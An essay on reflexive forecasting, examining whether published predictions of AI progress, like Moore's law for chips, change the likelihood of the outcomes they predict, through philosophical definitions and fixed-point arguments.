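# Reflexive Forecasting: Predictions of AI Progress That Influence AI Progress

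## What a reflexive forecast is, and who forecasts AI

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can make failure more likely by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. Weather forecasts are not reflexive. People may carry umbrellas in response to a rain forecast, but that doesn't change the chance of rain.

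*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), tells a parable about a bank run. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing and can pay out much of its money quickly. One Wednesday two dozen factory workers turn up at the counters, although their payday is usually Saturday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

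Merton invented this bank, but he meant it to help explain the failure of hundreds of real American banks in the 1930s. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main interest was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little work except strike-breaking. By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet cannot alter its orbit. In a footnote he called a prediction that fails because of how people react to it a "suicidal prophecy". Later writers rediscovered the idea of self-fulfilling prophecy under other names. Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

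Merton's wording requires a false belief, which is too narrow for technology forecasts, because a forecast may be reasonable when it is made and still shift the odds. On the wider definition, a reflexive forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes that outcome less likely. A self-fulfilling forecast in this sense can still turn out wrong, and a forecast that comes true may have had no effect, so the outcome alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Merton warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning.

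The response function gives the probability of an outcome for each forecast that someone might publish. Suppose a trusted newspaper is about to print the chance that a certain bank fails this month. If it prints 1%, depositors do nothing and the chance stays near 1%. If it prints 10%, nervous depositors withdraw their savings and the chance rises to perhaps 25%. If it prints 50%, everyone rushes to withdraw and the bank is almost sure to fail. (These numbers are illustrative.) For rain, the response function is constant, because publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather. The function also depends on the audience and the rules that apply to it. Where a government guarantees deposits, for example, depositors have less reason to run, so the same headline has less effect.

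### The terms, the forecasters and the audience

Most of the forecasts discussed here concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models drafted most of the report's text under its human authors' direction and review, so the studies it cites are stronger evidence than its own wording.

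A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another AI milestone will arrive, and its date depends heavily on which milestone the forecaster has in mind. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In their 2022 survey, the dates were 13 and 48 years later, at 2060 and 2164.

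Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Developers can train larger models only if somebody has paid for the chips. Some forecasters use the growth of compute to project when AGI will arrive, so their models also contain a forecast of how much investors will keep spending.

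Another common measure is a model's time horizon, reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR calculated in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

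Many kinds of people forecast AI progress. Academics survey researchers, and volunteers on platforms such as Metaculus post probabilities on defined questions. Modellers extrapolate compute, and groups such as METR and Epoch AI measure trends that others extend. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, although by early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate to around 2030. Some heads of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years as of early 2026. None of these forecasters has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it has not arrived yet. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 older predictions about AI and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

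Company heads stand out in that list because they also build the AI they forecast. A forecast of AI can be reflexive only by influencing people whose decisions affect AI, and those people fall into three groups. Developers decide which systems to train, how much compute to reserve and what research to staff. Investors, including large technology companies that pay for their own data centres, decide how much capital to commit and on what terms. Members of the public decide whether to use AI at work and at home, and whether to press their governments to restrict it.

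Merton's bank had one audience, and every depositor who believed the rumour had the same reason to withdraw their money. These three groups may react in opposing ways. A confident forecast that AGI is three years away may attract money that speeds up development and also provoke opposition that delays it. The response function for AI adds up these opposing reactions, so nobody can infer the net effect from the forecast's tone.

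### Moore's law: from observation to roadmap

Moore's law is the technology forecast that writers most often call self-fulfilling. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces its history. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor's research laboratory, to forecast the next ten years of the components business. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he mainly wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, would make electronics cheap. At the time, an integrated circuit cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and the military was the main customer.

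Moore argued from economics that, in any given year, a certain number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. With fewer, the maker underused the process, and with more, defects spoiled too many chips. He plotted a handful of points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a device with about sixty components that was still in Fairchild's laboratory, and saw that the number had doubled every year. He extended the line for another decade, or ten more doublings, and arrived at about 65,000 components by 1975. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview in Scientific American, he admitted that he had no feeling for how precise the line was, and that his argument had not needed precision.

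The trend still held until 1975, but there is little evidence that the forecast caused this. In Fortune's *Intel's Gordon Moore and Andy Grove* (2002), Moore, who co-founded Intel in 1968, denied that the law had driven the company in its early days and said he wasn't willing even to say "Moore's law" until about the late 1980s. Grove remembered it a little differently, saying that the founders never wrote the law into the company's mission because they took it for granted. Both men were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, but Moore also told Mollick that he doubted anybody had planned a business around the next forecast he made, in 1975.

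Moore revised his prediction in that next forecast. He divided the past gains among larger chips, finer lines and cleverer use of space, and concluded that the last of these was nearly exhausted. He expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two, after about five more years at the old pace. He was right about the new rate, but the slowdown came at once. He had been counting on a new type of memory chip, which proved so sensitive to natural radiation that Intel gave it up. Many writers credit him with a doubling time of eighteen months, but he never gave that figure, as he complained to Scientific American.

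Firms came to act on Moore's extrapolation gradually, and several people contributed to the change. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, gave the law its name. According to the trade magazine Bits&Chips, he took Moore's latest plots on visits to companies, academics and the military, and showed that transistors worked better as they shrank, when many people assumed the reverse. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, quotes Mead's account that Moore's observation "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going", that some engineers then did calculations that agreed, and that these calculations gave permission to others. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, published two widely read articles that reprinted Moore's graph. Mollick points out that Moore had plotted only chips near the limit of what the industry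 could make, leaving a gap from 1965 to 1968, and that Noyce's version omitted this qualification, so readers saw an unbroken law.

Competitors used Moore's law as a guide to each other. Moore thought it greatly helped Japanese chipmakers, who had found the industry's direction hard to read. Once they saw memory chips go from 1 to 4 to 16 megabits, they could predict the next size by multiplying by four.

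In the 1990s the American industry wrote the curve down as a plan. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The edition that the Semiconductor Industry Association published in late 1994 looked ahead to 2010, and Schaller found the continuation of Moore's law among its central assumptions, in the second paragraph. A set of dated targets from the roadmap, which appears in the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*, includes these:

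| Year | Smallest feature on the chip (micrometres) | Capacity of a standard memory chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 megabits |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 megabits |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 megabits |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 gigabit |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 gigabits |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 gigabits |

Capacity quadruples at every three-year step. That works out at a doubling every eighteen months, faster than the rate Moore had forecast in 1975.

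Chipmakers had strong reasons to keep to such a schedule. Moore compared the business to selling land. Finished silicon has always fetched roughly a billion dollars an acre, so a firm with an older process gets fewer and slower transistors from each acre. By 1996 he was calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", in an interview that Schaller quotes. He explained that everyone in the industry knew that a firm that left the curve would fall behind. Keeping up was expensive. Intel alone expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, which Moore reckoned was about a tenth of the industry's total.

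Moore's best evidence that the forecast changed the industry's pace is an episode in which the forecast proved wrong. For years the industry had introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. Moore recalled that once firms fully recognised this pattern, they began to move every two years to get ahead of one another. A forecast that only described the industry would not have changed the interval, but this one gave each firm a date to beat. In terms of the response function, publishing a forecast of three years produced an interval closer to two.

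It is harder to judge how much of the chip industry's progress Moore's law explains, since no second chip industry developed without it. Smaller transistors were faster and cheaper and used less power, so firms had good reason to shrink them whatever anyone predicted. Mollick also questions the law's accuracy. He argues that there were several laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that the public remembered them as one. He fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density had doubled about every 26 months, a rate that people attached to the law only afterwards. A forecast that people keep revising to match the results will look fulfilled whether or not it had any effect. Mollick still accepts that the law became self-fulfilling, and he thinks foreign competition was a large part of why the industry kept to it.

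For decades, experts forecast that Moore's law would soon end, and Schaller found in 1996 that they had consistently been wrong. Chipmakers read these forecasts and kept shrinking transistors. Only the forecast that firms had committed money and dates to had an effect.

### From chips to AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply the idea to AGI. They argue that optimistic forecasts may speed development by bringing in funding and talent and persuading regulators that the matter is urgent, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or breeding complacency. Their only worked example is Moore's law, with the 1996 remark taken from Schaller. That precedent makes the claim plausible, but it remains unproven for AI because they do not measure the effect there.

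It also affects their own assessment of the evidence. They rate capital investment as a highly robust signal of where AI is heading because it shows what the industry believes, and their ratings are supposed to account for how independent each signal is. But if optimistic forecasts attract investment, the spending partly reflects those forecasts, and a reader who counts both as evidence counts some of the same optimism twice.

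The chip precedent applies to some AI forecasts better than others. An engineer could build to "0.18 micrometres in 2001" and see within a few years whether the company had managed it. "AGI by 2030" gives an engineer no such specification, and in Grace's survey the forecasts for two versions of roughly the same idea were 69 years apart. An investor can still act on it, because deciding to fund a data centre requires only the belief that something valuable is coming. METR's time horizon is much closer to Moore's chart, with a few measured points, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a number that any developer can compare with its own next model.

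## Telling self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts from merely correct ones

If the time horizons of AI models keep doubling at the rate METR measured, the forecasters who extrapolated METR's trend will have been right, but their success won't show whether the published trend spurred developers on or only described what they were doing anyway. Philosophers of science have argued about such cases since the 1950s, though they were partly arguing about different things. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, complained that writers used the term "reflexive prediction" for distinct phenomena.

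### Four definitions

The standard example comes from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe him and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the four conditions Buck set in 1963 for calling a prediction reflexive. First, it would have changed from true to false, or from false to true, if it had been private instead of public, or public instead of private. Second, the people involved would not have held the beliefs they acted on if that status had been different. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Fourth, something about its publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least surprised somebody concerned.

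Later definitions dropped Buck's requirement of abnormality, although Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, found it perceptive. The requirement suits AI forecasts badly. If a company head forecasts AGI to raise money, and everybody expects the forecast to raise money, nothing abnormal has happened, so Buck's definition excludes the case.

Buck's test also requires publication to reverse the result. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, used an invented election to show why this is too strict. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and the ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall his way, which is one chance in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones because they want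 to back the expected winner. Now Smith can win only if all ten coins fall his way. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, but a definition that requires a guaranteed result excludes it. Kopec therefore called a prediction "weakly reflexive" if publishing it changes the probability of the event. The label is a little misleading, since the effect can be as large as it is here. Only this probabilistic version fits forecasts of AI, where no single publication could settle the outcome.

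King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, moved the emphasis from publishing a prediction to using it. They found four elements in a self-fulfilling prophecy:

1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible.
2. Somebody uses it.
3. The thing predicted is sensitive to that use.
4. The predicted outcome happens because of it.

King and Mertens's definition covers predictions that the people affected never see. For example, a lender who sees a bad credit score charges more for the loan, and the extra cost helps push the borrower into default. The definition also covers outcomes that would have happened anyway by another route. King and Mertens compare these to a forest fire started by a careless bonfire shortly before lightning would have started one, where the bonfire is still the cause. Under Kopec's definition, a prediction that only changes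 how an already certain outcome comes about is not reflexive, because it doesn't change the outcome's probability.

Harel rejects these earlier accounts for his purpose, though he builds on Buck's. He mainly objects that definitions based on publication include cases where nobody reacted to the prediction's content. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a certain group of journals, and his number would have been one too high. He publishes the prediction in one of those journals, which adds a paper and makes it true. Kopec's definition counts this as self-fulfilling. Harel wants to include only cases in which people believe the content and respond to it, which he proposes calling "reactivity".

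On his account, a theory is self-defeating for a group of people if its predictions of some quantity were true in an earlier period and false in a later one, and the group's belief in the later prediction explains a reaction that was enough to make it false. A theory is self-fulfilling if its earlier predictions were false and the group's belief in the later one explains a reaction that was enough to make it true. This definition covers a case that Buck missed, in which a theory has been public for years before people start to believe it.

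Harel also widens the range of subjects and actors. He imagines a physicist who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and an engineer who invents a way to stop it in response. The prediction comes from physics, but it is self-defeating because somebody could act on it. Buck's definition requires "social actors", whereas Harel's requires only agents that act on beliefs to reach goals. He thinks humans are the only such agents known so far, but he allows that advanced AI systems could qualify.

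### The unpublished case

These definitions combine into a single test for AI forecasts. Suppose a well-known forecaster announces that AI will do most office work by 2030. Someone has to hear the forecast, find it credible enough to use, and do something they would otherwise not have done, such as financing a data centre. That action then has to change the chance that the forecast comes true. If any of these steps is missing, the forecast does not affect the outcome, even if it proves accurate.

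The last step is to compare the outcome's chance with what it would have been if nobody had published the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 30% without publication and 40% with it. The forecast is self-fulfilling because it added ten percentage points, even though the outcome will probably not happen. Assume also that publication never prevents an outcome that would otherwise have happened. Then, if AI is doing most office work by 2030, the chance that the forecast caused this is (40 − 30)/40, or one in four, and the chance that it would have happened anyway is three in four.

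The size of the effect depends on which forecasts the imagined world leaves out. Dozens of people publish forecasts of AGI, and many give similar dates. If only one forecast were missing, investors would read much the same thing elsewhere, so its effect may be close to zero. The combined effect of all the forecasts may still be large. A forecaster who says "my report changed nothing" and a critic who says "these forecasts are driving the industry" can therefore both be right.

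Nobody can observe what would have happened if a forecast had not been published, and Harel counts this as a serious fault in every definition that relies on that comparison. He proposes looking instead at the theory's record before people believed it. A scientist who suspects that growers' reactions spoiled a wheat forecast can check whether the same theory gave good forecasts earlier, and can drop the suspicion if it never did. This check is useful, but it doesn't remove the need for the comparison. A theory can stop working for many reasons, and saying that a reaction *made* the prediction false means that the prediction would have been true without it. The check also requires an earlier period to examine, which exists for METR's time horizons but not for forecasts of AGI's arrival.

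### When one trend produces both forecast and outcome

The main objection to calling any AI forecast self-fulfilling is that the forecast and the outcome may have a common cause. It runs as follows:

1. A trend that anybody can see, such as the falling cost of compute, leads forecasters to predict more capable AI.
2. The same trend makes more capable AI likely, whether or not anybody predicts it.
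3. The people who fund and build AI watch the trend themselves, and would have made the same decisions if no forecaster had published.
4. So the outcome was as likely without the forecast as with it. People published the forecast, believed it and saw it come true, and it had no effect.

The argument depends on the third premise. An outcome can already be likely because of a trend and become more likely when a forecast persuades more people to bet on it. In Carver Mead's account of Moore's law, the engineers did not draw the conclusion until someone pointed it out to them. The trend may also depend on forecasts, since earlier ones may have attracted some of the investment behind it.

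The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* calls a merely correct expectation an "inductively derived prophecy". For example, a teacher notices that a pupil is able and expects good results, and the pupil gets them because of that ability. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the teacher's expectation leads to better teaching, which produces the results. The two look the same in the classroom, and those involved naturally assume the expectation was merely correct. But if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, the pupil would still have done well in the first case and less well in the second.

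Research on how people judge one another gives the objection some support. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (Jussim, 2015) reviews this research and concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but on average weak and fleeting, while people's perceptions are at least moderately accurate. So teachers mostly expect good results from pupils who would get them anyway. We can't safely assume the same of investment, where each person's action encourages the next and a small initial effect can grow.

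The cleanest way to test whether a forecast caused its own outcome is to plant one that no trend could have produced. In a study published in 1968, which King and Mertens use as their main example, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave every child in an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the children, chosen at random. Eight months later those children had gained more on the test than the rest. Because the names were random, nothing about the children could have caused both the forecast and the gain. Later repetitions are harder to interpret, because newspapers had covered the study and teachers may have become suspicious of such lists.

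Medical researchers have done the reverse and hidden a real treatment. They give one group of patients a painkiller openly and give another group the same drug through a drip without telling them. Any extra relief in the first group comes from believing in the treatment. The hidden dose corresponds to the unpublished forecast.

Researchers can't rerun the AI industry without a given forecast to see what would change. They could show the forecast to randomly chosen investors or students and see who changes their plans, but that would test only the first steps by which it might affect AI progress. The alternative is to look for cases where people happened to act on a false belief. After the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston 40% in 90 days, and later 50% in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal coupons between countries. He never attempted the trade, so the profits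 that early investors collected came from later investors, not from an underlying business. The equivalent for AI would be an influential forecast that turned out to rest on a mistake. If investment had followed the mistaken figure instead of the correct one, the underlying trend could not explain both the forecast and the investment.

Statistics can help where no such accident has occurred. Researchers studying Michigan schools tested whether teachers' expectations predicted pupils' later performance after controlling for earlier performance and many other characteristics. A similar study of AI would test whether spending rose more after a forecast than revenue, chip prices and recent results would predict. However, it could wrongly attribute to the forecast the effects of any cause the analyst left out.

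The direction of the change can also be informative. The chipmakers' move from a three-year to a two-year cycle, as Moore recalled it, is hard to explain by a common cause, which would have kept the interval at three. Buck's wheat example also has some data behind it. In *Futures Markets as Inverse Forecasters for Post-Harvest Wheat Prices*, Firch (1981) treated the price of wheat for future delivery as a public forecast and found apparently substantial evidence that prices after the harvest moved the opposite way. Forecasts that were merely poor would miss in either direction, so a regular reversal is better evidence of a reaction than any single failure. Firch considered this only indirect support for the idea that public forecasts defeat themselves.

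**When a correct forecast supports the theory behind it.** A forecast that influenced events may still have come from a sound theory, and Kopec worked out when its success counts in the theory's favour. In one example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by flipping coins. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. The relevant ratio is the probability that X wins if her theory is true, divided by the probability that X wins if it is false. If the ratio is above 1, a win for X supports the theory, and if it is below 1, a win for X counts against it.

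| What happens | Chance X wins if the theory is true | Chance X wins if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears the prediction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| All hear it, and B decides to vote for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| All hear it, and B and C vote for X if A doesn't | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| All hear it, and B and C vote for X if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

After the forecast is published, X winning can thus be weaker or stronger evidence for the theory, or even evidence against it. If publication guarantees that X wins, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the win is no evidence. Kopec admits that these cases are artificial. He also leaves open how to treat forecasts stated as probabilities, which include most careful forecasts of AI.

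King and Mertens also warn that self-fulfilling predictions hide their own mistakes. They imagine police software that, because of a bug, names future crime hotspots more or less at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots. Her officers record more crime there, and she concludes that the software works. Another captain uses the same list only to share out the difficult shifts fairly, without changing patrol levels. She sees the predictions fail and has reason to complain.

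Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, doubts that reflexivity itself matters much for scientific method. After comparing cases with and without it, he concludes that the real problem is fragility, meaning relations that hold only occasionally and are hard to predict. Harel thinks self-defeating reactions are one cause of fragility. Northcott's point is a good one for someone who only wants accurate forecasts, but someone deciding whether to publish a forecast still needs to know what effects publishing it will have.

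### Hard cases

A forecast kept secret until its date has passed cannot affect the outcome through publication, so it is merely right or wrong unless its author acts on it. Buck's definition can still make it reflexive even if nobody acts on it, because he also counted private predictions that publication would have falsified. Suppose instead that the head of an AI company privately predicts AGI by 2030 and orders chips accordingly. King and Mertens would call this prediction self-fulfilling if the chips brought AGI about, since somebody used it. Under a definition that requires publication, it would be a private plan with large effects.

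A forecast may also persuade only people who cannot affect the outcome. If its readers have no money in AI, no job in an AI laboratory and no influence over a government, the forecast does not change the chance of the outcome, even if some of them rearrange their lives. But people with no individual influence may still affect the outcome by passing the forecast on or by voting in large numbers.

A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could change what people call AGI. If a company releases a strong but limited system in 2030, commentators who have expected AGI for years may accept it as AGI. King and Mertens distinguish effects on the thing predicted from effects on how people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may teach her better, or may only mark her essays more generously. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* excludes generous marking as confirmation bias, while King and Mertens include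 it. Whether the AGI forecast fulfils itself depends on its wording. The commentators' acceptance helps fulfil a forecast that people will say AGI has arrived, but not a forecast that AI will do most economically valuable work. Generous marking can do little to fulfil a prediction that a pupil will get at least forty out of fifty on a multiple-choice test, and generous judgment can do just as little for an AI forecast with an equally strict criterion.

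The hard part of identifying a self-defeating warning is showing that the danger was real. Suppose researchers warn that AI will cause a disaster within five years, parliament passes a law, and no disaster follows. The warning was self-defeating only if a disaster had been likely, the law made it less likely, and parliament would not have passed the law anyway. An earlier accident, for example, might have prompted both the warning and the law. Harel considers the snow leopard a clear real case. Many scientists once expected it to die out soon, governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. His reading is plausible, but the record would look the same if the early estimates had been too gloomy. A warning in the form "unless parliament acts, there will be a disaster" does not become false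 when parliament acts, so it can prompt a law without defeating itself.

### Targets, promises, hype and Goodhart's law

If a company announces that it will train a model with ten times its present compute by the end of next year, and then does so, King and Mertens would not call the company's announcement a fulfilled prediction. A prediction is supposed to match the world, whereas someone who sets a target means to make the world match it. They argue that a statement stops being a prediction once everybody involved treats it as a means of producing the outcome. By the 1990s, chipmakers knew that they were keeping Moore's law going themselves, so on this view their roadmap was closer to a shared plan. On the probabilistic definition, their awareness makes no difference as long as publishing the curve made its continuation more likely.

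The company's announcement can still be a forecast to outsiders. Suppliers may expand and rivals may order chips because they believe it. The same announcement can therefore be a target inside the company and a reflexive forecast outside it, and each role needs its own test. The test for the company is whether going public made success more likely, perhaps by attracting money or making failure embarrassing, or whether the internal plan would have been enough.

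Unlike a target, a promise creates an obligation to somebody else. A laboratory that promises to release a model safely and fails has broken its word, while a forecaster who wrongly expected a safe release has only made an error. Hype is harder to separate from forecasting because it often takes the same form, but the speaker chooses the claim for its effect and not because the evidence supports it. King and Mertens describe a predictor who makes an insincere prediction, expecting others to take it at face value. This works only while enough of the audience remains unaware of the insincerity. The speaker's sincerity matters in judging the speaker, but the effect on the outcome depends on what listeners believe and do.

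Goodhart's law holds that when people use a measure as a target, it stops measuring well. Developers who tune a model to a well-known test can raise its score without making it much better at the work the test was supposed to represent, even if nobody has made a forecast. *Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2023) studies a related problem, in which people who know that researchers are observing them act in ways that make the measurements unreliable. Harel distinguishes such reactions to being measured from reactions to a prediction. In AI the two can combine. If forecasters predict that time horizons will reach a month by a certain date, and developers meet the date by training their models on tasks like METR's, the measured time horizon will match the forecast, but the models will be less capable at other work than that figure implies.

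## Whether a published forecast can allow for its own effect

A forecaster who knows that publication will move the outcome can try to correct for the effect. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will automate coding by a set date, and expects that publishing 30% would attract enough investment to raise the chance to 35%. She could publish 35% instead, but the higher number would attract a little more investment, so it would also be too low. Economists were debating whether such corrections can ever produce a correct forecast long before anyone forecast AGI.

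### Morgenstern's objection

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought a published forecast could not allow for its own effect. In the 1920s he spent time at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service forecast the business cycle from a set of curves. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) describes the book Morgenstern wrote there and published in Austria in 1928. He thought an economy too complex for the regular patterns the service was looking for. His other objection would hold even with better data. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure."

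Morgenstern's example was the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes boards a train to Dover. If Moriarty expects to catch him there, Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty should expect that too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Morgenstern saw an endless chain of guesses and counter-guesses, which he thought could only get worse with more than two people. But Holmes is a special case, because his aim is to make Moriarty's prediction false. An investor who reads an AI forecast has no such aim, and may well do things that help the forecast come true.

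### The fixed-point argument

Two papers published in 1954 used the same mathematics to address whether a published forecast can allow for its own effect. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity. They distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would come true even though people reacted to it. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published prediction may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog.

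Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's answer as a drawing exercise. The published forecast runs along the bottom of a square, from 0 to 1, and the resulting outcome runs up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function, which gives the outcome for each published forecast, is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If the line is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecaster who publishes the number at that point, called a fixed point of the response function, will be right after everyone has reacted.

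The one-dimensional version is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which all three men relied on, extends it to several quantities at once. The argument requires only that the outcome have an upper and a lower limit, as a probability always does, and that the response be continuous, meaning that it never jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events lie in making a correct private prediction.

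*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) therefore calls Morgenstern's conjecture false. This is fair, since his claim covered every widely accepted forecast and a single continuous response function is enough to refute it. But the proof shows only that a correct forecast exists when the response is continuous. The forecaster still has to find that forecast, and some responses are discontinuous.

### Four invented response functions

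Let p be the published chance that AI will automate coding by a set date, and f(p) the chance once that forecast is published. A forecast is correct when f(p) = p. The table gives four invented response functions. Its third column shows what happens when a forecaster starts at 0.70 and, at each revision, publishes the chance that her last forecast produced.

| How people respond | f(p) | Revisions after 0.70 | Correct forecasts |
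|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts attract investment | 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375, then settling | 0.40 |
| Forecasts provoke opposition | 0.7 − 0.5p | 0.35, 0.525, 0.4375, then settling | 0.467 |
| A forecast of 0.5 or more triggers a restriction | 0.7 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.3 | 0.30, 0.70, 0.30, never settling | none |
| Investors copy one another | 0.1 + 0.8p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.776, 0.838, 0.871, then settling | 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 |

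Where forecasts attract investment, the chance starts at 20% and rises by five points for every ten points in the published forecast. The correct forecast therefore satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.40. The forecaster who began by publishing 30% was approaching this number as she moved to 35% and then 37.5%.

Where forecasts provoke opposition, a forecast that is too high produces a chance that is too low, and vice versa. Successive revisions therefore alternate between too high and too low. Each error is half the size of the one before, so Morgenstern's chain of reactions and counter-reactions in this case converges on 0.467.

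Repeated revision may never settle even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.70 and keeps revising will alternate between 0.30 and 0.70, although 0.50 would be correct. If she knows f, she can find the correct forecast by solving f(p) = p before she publishes anything.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation of the economic model, including how far people will believe her. The correct forecast depends on how far they do. In the investment example, suppose the audience gives the forecast only half the expected weight, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.25p. The correct forecast then falls to about 0.267. If the forecaster overrates her influence and publishes 0.40, the result is 0.30.

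Small errors can have lasting effects too. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, who modelled a farm product whose growers must commit themselves before they know the price. With a perfect public forecast, the price swung less and less until it settled. With an imperfect forecast that growers believed, even partly, the price never reached equilibrium. AI forecasters are in a much worse position than the forecasters in Rothschild's model, since they can't even be sure whether f slopes up or down.

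### When the response jumps

In the restriction example, any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the chance is then 0.7. Any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because a government restricts AI and the chance falls to 0.3. The line jumps over the diagonal, so no published forecast can be correct, and Morgenstern is right about this one case.

Writers disagree about how often real responses to forecasts jump. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) among writers who think smooth reaction functions misdescribe society and conclude that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. Thresholds are common. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed cutoff. A company would also have a threshold if it ordered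 chips only once forecasts made AGI by 2030 look more likely than not.

Others objected to the use of continuous quantities. In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon could not justify using them, and that mathematics alone can't establish any fact about society, even about what is possible. He also thought the proof unnecessary, because published election predictions had already come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), which also attacked Simon's argument, connected the dispute to a larger one over whether all sciences share one method. Opponents of that view had cited self-defeating predictions as evidence that social science cannot predict as physics does, and Simon's theorem threatened to undermine that evidence. John Barrow raised the mathematical objection as late as 1998, writing in a letter to *Times Higher Education*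 that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices."

The mathematical point is correct but usually matters little. In an electorate of 1,000, vote shares can change only in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, so an exactly correct prediction may not exist. But if voters react at different thresholds, a slight change in the prediction moves only a few votes, and some prediction will be right to within a few tenths of a point. The gap between prediction and result becomes serious only when many people react at the same number, as in the restriction example. The problem is smaller still for probability forecasts. Even if each investor's choice is yes or no, the chance of the outcome can rise smoothly with the forecast when nobody knows each investor's exact threshold.

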